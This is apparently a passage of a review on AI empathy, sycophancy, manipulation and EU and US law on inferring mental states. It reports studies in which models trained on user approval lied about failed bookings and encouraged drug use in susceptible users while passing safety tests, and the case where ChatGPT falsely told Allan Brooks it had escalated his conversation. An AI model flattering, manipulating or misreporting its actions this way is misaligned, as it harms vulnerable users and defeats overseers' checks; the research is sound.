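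- Any retraining might have caused the errors. The researchers therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Compared with the originals, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had included this control for only two models.
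- The training method might have been to blame. When the researchers simply instructed models to be warm, accuracy also tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently.

Results on standard tests suggest that the warm models still had most of the relevant knowledge but were less likely to give users unwelcome answers. This is a serious problem for a system meant to resolve confusion. A saver who writes "I'm feeling really low, and I think the pension stops when my pot runs out" needs a correction, and warmth training made models worse at correcting people in this situation.

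The five models date from 2024, and companies now use more elaborate training that may preserve accuracy better. The researchers also added the emotional sentences artificially, and real users may seldom combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. Warm and cold replies may also differ in ways other than warmth. The experiments show that training for a caring style can change the content of the answers, even when the training replies are meant to keep the facts, but they don't show that a warm system must be inaccurate.

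### Is empathy without feeling a pretence?

Some philosophers and psychologists think that an AI system cannot be empathic, however well it writes. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that empathy is in principle beyond medical AI, according to *Why care resists coding*, a paper on the ethics of care. If empathy requires feeling, better engineering cannot give it to a system that feels nothing. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* accepts that AI will probably recognise emotions well, but says that any response that seems to share an experience is untruthful, however eloquent.

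Perry (2023) raises a different objection in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. A friend who listens for an hour has chosen to spend that time on this person. A chatbot gives up nothing by listening and is available to everybody, so its attention cannot show that the recipient matters in particular. This objection would apply even if the chatbot's reply were perfectly accurate and comforting, and it fits the finding that some people will wait for a human who only reads their story.

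*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) considers what people gain from AI's expressions of empathy, leaving aside whether AI can really be empathic. People can feel heard and validated by these expressions even when they know a machine produced them. Some also confide more readily in a machine because they are less afraid of judgement, and in one earlier experiment people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. Humans tire of giving empathy and favour their own group. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that AI avoids both faults, but they base this on their own informal trials of ChatGPT.

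They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to offer such empathy without disclosing that it comes from AI. They also warn that endless, unconditional support could make human friends seem inadequate or encourage users in harmful behaviour.

The two sides disagree mainly about what makes empathy valuable. An AI system cannot provide it if its value comes from somebody choosing to care, but can provide at least some of it if its value comes from the recipient feeling understood. The evidence doesn't settle this, since people can feel heard by a chatbot and still want a person. Perry and Inzlicht have since written a review together, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), which describes both the high ratings for AI's language and the continuing preference for humans.

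*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the field, points out that requiring empathy to include feeling is stricter than the usual standard in health care. Health researchers usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI system could plausibly meet this definition, but sounding as if it understands would not be enough.

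### Which objections apply to a system that claims no feeling?

A chatbot that never says it is sorry or that it cares, and only tries to work out what the user has misunderstood, can't be accused of pretending to feel emotion. It could still pretend to understand, for example by writing "I see exactly what's confusing you" before a generic explanation. But users can test a claim to understand, unlike a claim to feel, because they can correct the chatbot if it names the wrong misunderstanding.

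Perry's argument about sacrifice also mostly doesn't apply here. Few people want an explanation of pension rules to require a sacrifice from whoever gives it, and a clear leaflet is just as useful when a million copies are printed. The argument still matters when people want to be understood for its own sake. Someone who describes a bereavement, for example, may not be satisfied with an accurate summary of their situation.

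Other objections to artificial empathy apply at least as strongly to systems that only model a user's state. *Why care resists coding* cites work by Van Dijke and colleagues on how empathy can go wrong through projection, misrecognition and unequal power. None of these requires the system to express emotion. A chatbot that mistakes a tired specialist for a beginner has misrecognised them, and its polite, neutral tone may make the mistake harder to notice. If it classifies a saver as overloaded and leaves out the tax rules, the omission has financial consequences, and the saver may never learn about it. The same paper stresses responsiveness and accountability to vulnerable people, and removing emotional language from a system doesn't make it accountable.

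Modelling a user's state also raises a concern similar to Inzlicht and colleagues' worry about human relationships. A person who gets used to a system that explains things as often as they ask might lose patience with a colleague who explains something only once. An accurate estimate of when someone is confused or tired is also useful to anyone who wants to exploit them, even if the system never mentions feelings.

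### Can understanding be separated from tone?

Critics of this distinction can argue that people do not process facts and feelings separately, and that confusion may itself be an emotion. A saver frightened of poverty in old age may be too preoccupied to follow even a well-ordered explanation without some reassurance first. A system that ignored the fear would have an incomplete model of the saver's cognitive state, because the fear is part of why they cannot follow.

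Tone also carries information. A saver who hears "Many people read it that way" learns that the leaflet is misleading and that they have not been stupid. "Don't worry" implies that the risk is small, which may be false. A blunt "No, that's wrong" makes the same correction as a gentler sentence but may stop the saver from asking the next question. On this view, the plain reply about the pension is clear partly because its neutral tone suits that user, and a more anxious one might need different wording.

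Some of the evidence supports this. In the study by Suh and colleagues, one participant found it "really helpful" that the chatbot acknowledged their anxiety before giving advice, while another gave a reply the lowest rating because it was "jumping to solutions right away". AutoTutor's sympathetic remarks may also have helped students who knew little. But warmth can also be unhelpful, as it was when the chatbot in Kuo and colleagues' experiment was overly polite.

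Understanding and tone therefore affect each other, but researchers can still measure them separately. They could give each confused user a warm or plain reply that either corrects the misunderstanding or misses it. They could then ask how understood the user felt and separately test whether the user can apply the explanation to a new case. If warmth improved test performance only when the reply contained the correction, it would be helping people take in the explanation. If warmth made people feel understood even when the reply missed the misunderstanding, it would be hiding the failure. Saying "this is clear now" would not count as evidence of understanding, since the saver who received the warm reply might well say that too.

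The practical problem for developers is to make a model warmer while ensuring that it still corrects users' mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding models for both accuracy and warmth during training, or giving them examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would work. A warm reply to the saver could begin "That wording catches a lot of people out", as long as it then explains that the payments continue after the pot is gone.

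## When does adapting to a user's state become manipulation?

A system that can tell when a person is tired or confused could use that information to help them or take advantage of them. Manipulation influences people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, though philosophers disagree about which features are essential to it.

Suppose someone is looking at used cars on a dealer's website late at night, and the dealer's chatbot infers from spelling mistakes and repeated questions that the buyer is tired. The chatbot could suggest leaving the decision until morning, or it could press the buyer, using only true statements, to sign a finance agreement now.

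### Is it manipulation to press a tired buyer?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. By this definition, the chatbot manipulates the buyer, who can see that it is pressing them but not that it is doing so because they are tired. Secretly postponing the decision, for example by hiding the finance offer until morning, would also be manipulation. But if the chatbot said that the buyer seemed tired and then pressed anyway, the influence would no longer be hidden. Critics object that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious to their targets. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new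 phone doesn't hide their intention either.

Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulators use deception or play on a supposed weakness. He counted pressure as manipulative only if it targets a weakness that leaves the person unable to resist. If tiredness has that effect on a buyer, a chatbot that presses them to buy is manipulating them, whether or not it mentions the tiredness. Postponing the sale isn't manipulative, because it lets the weakness pass. Michael Cholbi's work suggests that tiredness might matter because people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. But it is hard to say what counts as a weakness. Some people shop at midnight because their children are finally asleep, and a chatbot that kept telling them to wait would be treating a sensible habit as a weakness.

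Michael Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as influencing people by a method chosen because it works, without caring whether it shows them a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A car dealer's chatbot that presses tired buyers to sign is manipulative in this sense if it does so only because tired buyers sign more often. Postponing a sale can also be manipulative. A dealer might discover that buyers who sleep on a decision return fewer cars, and delay sales only because of that, without giving buyers any reason to wait. The definition may be too broad, since dressing smartly to sell cars also gives buyers no reason to buy one.

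The table shows which responses would count as manipulation under each definition.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Exploited weakness | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses without mentioning tiredness | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it presses only because this sells cars |
| Says the buyer seems tired, then presses | No | Yes | Yes, if it presses only because this sells cars |
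| Hides the offer until morning | Yes | No | Probably |
| Suggests waiting and explains why | No | No | No |

Only an open suggestion to wait is non-manipulative under every definition, so a designer can avoid manipulation without first settling the philosophical dispute. Some philosophers doubt that it can be settled. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that a case is more clearly manipulative when it combines more features such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want.

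The dealer can't excuse the pressure by saying that any reply would influence the buyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a job applicant still may not push a rival out just before the doors close.

Good intentions don't settle the matter either. Many philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can outweigh this. Secretly hiding the offer might be justified if nothing else would prevent a ruinous purchase, but persuading the buyer openly would still be better.

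### How can a model learn to manipulate without anyone intending it?

Some definitions of manipulation require an intention to exploit or mislead. Even if neither a chatbot nor its developers have that intention, training on users' approval can produce the same behaviour. Users approve of good advice, but some also approve of flattery and false reassurance.

Suppose that 98 of every 100 users approve when a chatbot argues against a harmful plan, while the other two approve only when it encourages them. A chatbot that always argues against the plan pleases 98 users, and one that always encourages it pleases two, but one that can tell the groups apart pleases all 100. Training on user approval therefore rewards the model most for identifying the susceptible users and treating them differently, even though nobody asked it to do this.

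*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated this effect. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

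The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action, or answers to political questions. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to earn approval. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky actions, and agreed with extreme political views.

In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the descriptions of the others implied that they made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in the susceptible users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could evidently use other cues.

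Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language, probably because those tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples during training, even up to 75 per cent of the data, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the model was safer.

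Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data also had mixed results. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. That question is harder to recognise as manipulation, because a considerate assistant might ask it too.

Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading a model's stated reasons may not be enough to detect the problem. Those reasons also can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because they don't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

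The study used simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the users' feedback was unrealistic. Similar harms appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to Llama. The study shows that training on approval can produce such harms, but not that any company's chatbot singles out vulnerable people.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

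OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause of the model's sycophancy. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

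OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before the release. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The updated GPT-4o isn't known to have singled out susceptible users, as the model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues did. But both models were trained partly on users' approval, which was poor evidence of whether they were safe.

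### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

The simplest explanation of sycophancy is that people reward agreement, so models learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after training on human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on three datasets of human choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim.

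The way researchers collect preferences also seems to matter. When users made a moral or personal claim that called for correction, people on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries, people slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training on human preferences can therefore make a model too agreeable, but it doesn't always.

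Developers often replace human ratings with those of a second model, and the instructions given to that model can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that their tests had linked to sycophancy. Nobody told Claude to encourage flattery, but its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoided correcting users who were factually wrong. After training on such criteria, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on criteria that played down the same values. The difference is modest, and values picked at random had no consistent effect.

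### What sycophancy does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The forum is sometimes wrong, but probably not in half of these cases.

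The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the effect of an agreeable reply or chatbot relative to a critical one.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
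|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement. People still rated the agreeable replies as better and trusted their source more. In two of the experiments, they were also about 13 per cent more willing to return for advice. Training a chatbot on such ratings would reward replies that make conflicts harder to resolve.

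Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label significantly reduced the effect on people's judgement. Training a model to be warm can increase sycophancy, but these results suggest that giving an already sycophantic model a cooler tone would not protect users.

The experiments had no neutral comparison because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than agreement making them less willing. The study also measured intentions and letters after a single exchange and did not follow what happened to the relationships.

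Sycophancy fits some definitions of manipulation better than others. It may play on people's wish for approval, and it is indifferent to reasons, because the model may agree whether or not the user is right. It is also partly hidden, because participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair" and could not see that it would have endorsed someone else's version of the dispute just as readily.

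### Does memory make sycophancy worse?

A system that remembers a user can adapt to what they know, but it can also work out what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Later studies have found that memory increases sycophancy in many models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models different kinds of information about the user, followed by messages that invited inappropriate agreement. The table shows how much each kind of information changed the rate of such agreement, compared with the message alone.

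| Information before the user's message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.5 |

Giving the models somebody else's profile made little difference, so they were not simply reacting to extra text. With the user's own profile, all 14 became more sycophantic, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can evidently limit the effect. However, the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

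In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models a request for personal advice, with or without information from these conversations. Short memory profiles increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

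The researchers also had two of the models explain political topics. The explanations moved roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to a participant's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views accurately. So better inference about users can make this kind of sycophancy worse.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested how models respond when their stored memories include a user's beliefs or claimed identity. On financial questions, the models inappropriately went along with these memories 98.6 per cent of the time on average. Turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. A chatbot that has stored "prefers the lump sum" may therefore give that saver a less balanced explanation of the monthly pension than it would give a stranger. It could reduce this risk by using memory to choose examples and vocabulary, but ignoring stored opinions when it assesses the options.

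### Does knowing a person make an AI more persuasive?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as demographic information. In debates where one kind of opponent was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal details beat humans without them 64.4 per cent of the time. This comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information it has, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, although it was widely cited as evidence that personalisation is powerful.

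The effect of the personal details is less certain. The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with them than without them, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this claim after the researchers found a calculation error. The details raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to 127.6. An increase in the odds of *x* per cent corresponds to a winning rate of (100 + *x*) / (200 + *x*), so the original result, an increase of 81.2 per cent, corresponds to a winning rate of 64.4 per cent. By the same formula, GPT-4 with personal details would beat GPT-4 without them about 60 per cent of the time, with a range of 49 to 69 per cent, so the benefit could be large or absent.

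Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had far more data, with about 91,000 persuasive conversations. They tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations labelled with participants' opinions, reasons and nine personal and political details, such as age and party.
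- They used the same information to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Personalisation increased persuasion much less than using a larger model or training it to persuade. The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of checkable factual claims in the conversation.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares personalised AI with people, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalisation with other ways to improve an AI. GPT-4 may beat human debaters mainly because it argues well, and a small benefit from personalisation would fall within the wide interval in the correction. The studies also used different information, and demographic details reveal little about why somebody holds an opinion. Even without a profile, a model can respond to a person's objections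 during the conversation, so the "generic" version is already partly tailored. This may explain why tailored counterevidence works well against conspiracy beliefs while demographic targeting adds little.

Inaccurate personalisation can backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations, written by people and language models, in two studies. Appeals personalised for the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one study. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both. A seller who relies on a poor user model could therefore lose sales.

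Most of this research concerns lasting traits and opinions. Researchers have only begun to study whether a system can persuade people more effectively by detecting that they are tired or overloaded. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines a language model that adapts its persuasion to signals from people's bodies without telling them. The paper measures how persuasive people find the model separately from how much their attitudes change, because earlier experiments had changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

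Information could persuade people partly because they can't check it all. A tired buyer who receives 20 true claims about a car loan may give in without having understood them. A chatbot could use overload to persuade someone this way without having any personal details about them.

Tests of manipulation also need to distinguish trying from succeeding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and give participants' decisions real consequences. A model that often tries to manipulate people but fails may become dangerous when its abilities improve. Checking only a model's wording would miss manipulation that succeeds without any recognisable technique.

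### Changing beliefs through action

An AI agent that can send files, arrange meetings or reorder a web page can influence what people believe without arguing with them. The June 2026 tests measured this ability by having models move people and objects between rooms. A model could create a false belief without anyone lying, by sending a character away and then moving an object, much as Anne moves Sally's marble.

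Across all 600 tasks, GPT-5 produced the required beliefs about 80 per cent of the time. All the models, like the human participants, did better when the beliefs were true. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with false beliefs were about a sixth of those with true ones. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging, since it suggests that deception is harder for models than honest communication. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, so future models may not have this difficulty.

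The characters always went where the model sent them, but real people would not always do so. The researchers also gave the models their goals, so the tests show that the models can mislead, not that they are inclined to. That ability still matters for the tired buyer, because a sales agent could show favourable reviews just as the buyer's attention fades and leave the repair history for the last page. Every item would be genuine, so a monitor that searched the chatbot's messages for false statements would find none.

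### Goodbyes

Companion apps offer an ongoing relationship with an AI character. When a user says goodbye, the system doesn't have to infer much about what they want. But *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that the characters often responded to a goodbye with an emotional appeal, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, such appeals kept people in the conversation longer.

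*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classes output that steers users towards prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction as a "dark pattern", meaning design that works against the user. The appeals show a limit of the hidden-influence definition, because the user can read every word of them. They fit the other definitions better, because they play on loneliness or reluctance to be rude, and because a character's supposed sadness is a poor reason to stay up late. A companion app that said "Good night, we can carry on tomorrow" would adapt to the same signal without working against the user.

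### A million words of agreement

In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent weeks in conversation with ChatGPT and came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. With his permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. ChatGPT supported Brooks's beliefs that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. It also urged him to contact the US National Security Agency and other government bodies. OpenAI had already withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so reversing that update had not removed the danger.

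When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and later that it had marked the conversation for people to examine as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do either, and could not see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its memories.

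ChatGPT's replies closely fitted Brooks's state each time, treating him as important when he was excited and reassuring him when he was distressed. One case can't show how often this happens or how much of the delusion the chatbot caused. But OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts, so the pattern was visible in the text.

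## Which laws and design choices limit misuse of inferred mental states?

A car dealer's chatbot that presses a tired buyer to sign is manipulative under several philosophical definitions, but the legal tests are narrower. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

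### When is manipulation illegal in the EU?

The Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or a particular social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Neither ban depends on the kind of data the system uses, so both cover a chatbot that has only the user's words.

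The ban on exploitation would probably not help the tired buyer, because tiredness is not a listed vulnerability. Under the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique, that the buyer would otherwise have decided differently, and that the harm was significant. An unaffordable loan might count as significant harm, but a slightly overpriced car probably wouldn't. EU rules on unfair commercial practices also forbid traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement, though ordinary tiredness is unlikely to be that serious.

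Both bans can apply to a system that distorts people's behaviour even if its developer never intended it to. But the word "purposefully" makes it debatable whether the law covers a model that has learned from users' approval to flatter the susceptible ones, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

### Does the ban on inferring emotions cover text?

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban is stricter because nobody has to prove harm. The European Commission applies it only to inferences from biometric data, which are data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or gait. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from such data. The Commission applies the same limit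 to the ban so that all the Act's rules on inferring emotions have the same scope.

On this reading, the ban does not cover inference from text alone, but it does cover inference from keystrokes, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation. Since the ban itself is worded more broadly, a court could in principle extend it to text.

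The EU AI Act's introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as an emotion, so the rules on emotion recognition don't cover a device that warns a drowsy driver.

Confusion almost certainly counts as an emotion under the Act, although neither the Act's list of emotions nor the guidelines name it. The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. It regards inferring students' interest and attention as banned. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also include "curious" and "bored" among the emotions that a smart watch might infer. A regulator who accepts those would find it hard to exclude confusion, even if psychologists decide it is not an emotion.

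Overload is harder to classify. The European Commission says employers may not monitor stress levels in general, but they may detect stress or poor concentration that would create a specific danger, such as when someone is working around dangerous machines. A system that detects only tiredness would therefore be outside the ban, while one that detects that an office worker feels overwhelmed would probably be inside it, even though both might use the same heart-rate sensor.

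### A camera and a chatbot in the same classroom

The ban covers a school camera that tells the teacher which pupils look confused, because the camera infers a mental state from faces in an educational institution. The ban applies even if the school wants to help the pupils. The medical exception could cover a device that helps students with autism, but not one that assesses motivation or satisfaction with learning. The school may use eye tracking to check whether pupils look at unauthorised material during an online exam, but not to infer that they are anxious.

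The school could instead replace the camera with a chatbot that infers confusion from typing. The ban wouldn't apply if the chatbot analysed only what pupils write, such as "I still don't see why you flip the fraction", but it would if the chatbot also analysed how they type, such as their pauses between keys. An AI tutor that infers uncertainty from a pupil's voice would be banned too, but it would probably be legal if it analysed only a transcript.

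| System | Covered by the ban on inferring emotions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School camera that flags confused pupils | Almost certainly | It uses faces, and confusion probably counts as an emotion |
| School chatbot that infers confusion from typing rhythm | Almost certainly | Keystrokes are biometric data |
| School chatbot that infers confusion from words | No, on the Commission's reading | Text is not biometric data |
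| Language app with a camera that a learner chooses to use at home | No | No educational institution requires it |
| Call-centre software that detects employees' anger from their voices | Yes | It monitors people at work |
| Call-centre software that detects customers' anger from their voices | No | Customers are not at work |

A chatbot that analyses words may still face other rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if the results are used only to steer their learning. An AI tutor that estimates mastery in a school could therefore need risk management, documentation and human oversight, even if it has no camera.

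The Act is only partly justified in treating faces and text differently. Its introductory text describes emotion recognition as unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise, but a language model's ratings of frustration in a transcript can be unreliable too, as the Orange researchers found. A school also has the same power over its pupils whether it analyses their faces or their writing. However, people can choose their words more easily than their expressions, and a camera can record a whole class without anyone agreeing to a conversation. Banning all inference from text would also make it illegal for an AI tutor to respond to a student who writes "I'm lost".

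### Which rules apply in December 2026?

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act on 27 July 2026. It kept the bans on manipulation, exploitation and inferring emotions at work and in education, but delayed the rules for high-risk systems. In the regulation, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

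| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on manipulation, exploitation and inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including permitted forms of emotion recognition |
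| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

The law firm Cobalt says the transparency duties were not postponed along with the high-risk rules. In its July guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2026) says whoever uses an emotion recognition system must tell people about it no later than their first exposure to it. For instance, a video game that records players' faces could show a notice before it starts. The notice doesn't have to explain why the system is in use, and giving notice doesn't make an unlawful use lawful.

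This duty also depends on biometric data. A chatbot must disclose that it is an AI system, but the emotion recognition rule does not require it to disclose that it has inferred sadness or confusion from a user's words. According to the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, the Act does not specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk, although one that analysed emotions in a user's voice could be.

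### Does privacy law protect a guess?

A practice that the AI Act does not ban may still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The GDPR applies to information about an identifiable person, including opinions and guesses. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a note that a pension saver "seems confused about annuities" is the saver's personal data if the company can link it to them.

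The company therefore needs a legal basis for the note, may not keep it longer than necessary, and must generally show it to the saver on request. The saver can also ask the company to correct inaccurate data, but an estimate of a past state of mind is difficult to prove wrong.

Health data have stronger protection. The Court ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive if somebody could deduce a sensitive fact from it. An inference that a user is suicidal would very probably qualify, but an inference that they are confused about a pension probably wouldn't. The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. The European Commission notes that the GDPR counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, so a camera that reads expressions without identifying anyone can fall under the AI Act's definition but not the GDPR's.

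The United States has no comparable general federal law, but some state privacy laws cover inferences about people. Under California's privacy act, personal information includes inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's characteristics, psychological trends, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences even if the company generated them itself.

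These rights work best for stored labels. If a model's estimate exists only in its activations during a reply, the company has no record to hand over, and the user probably doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

### Companion laws and the suits against OpenAI

New York and California were among the first American states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a person. California's law also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

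These laws require some inferences about users' mental states rather than ban them all, since an operator can't respond to suicidal thoughts without detecting them. Their reach is also limited. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the car dealer's chatbot.

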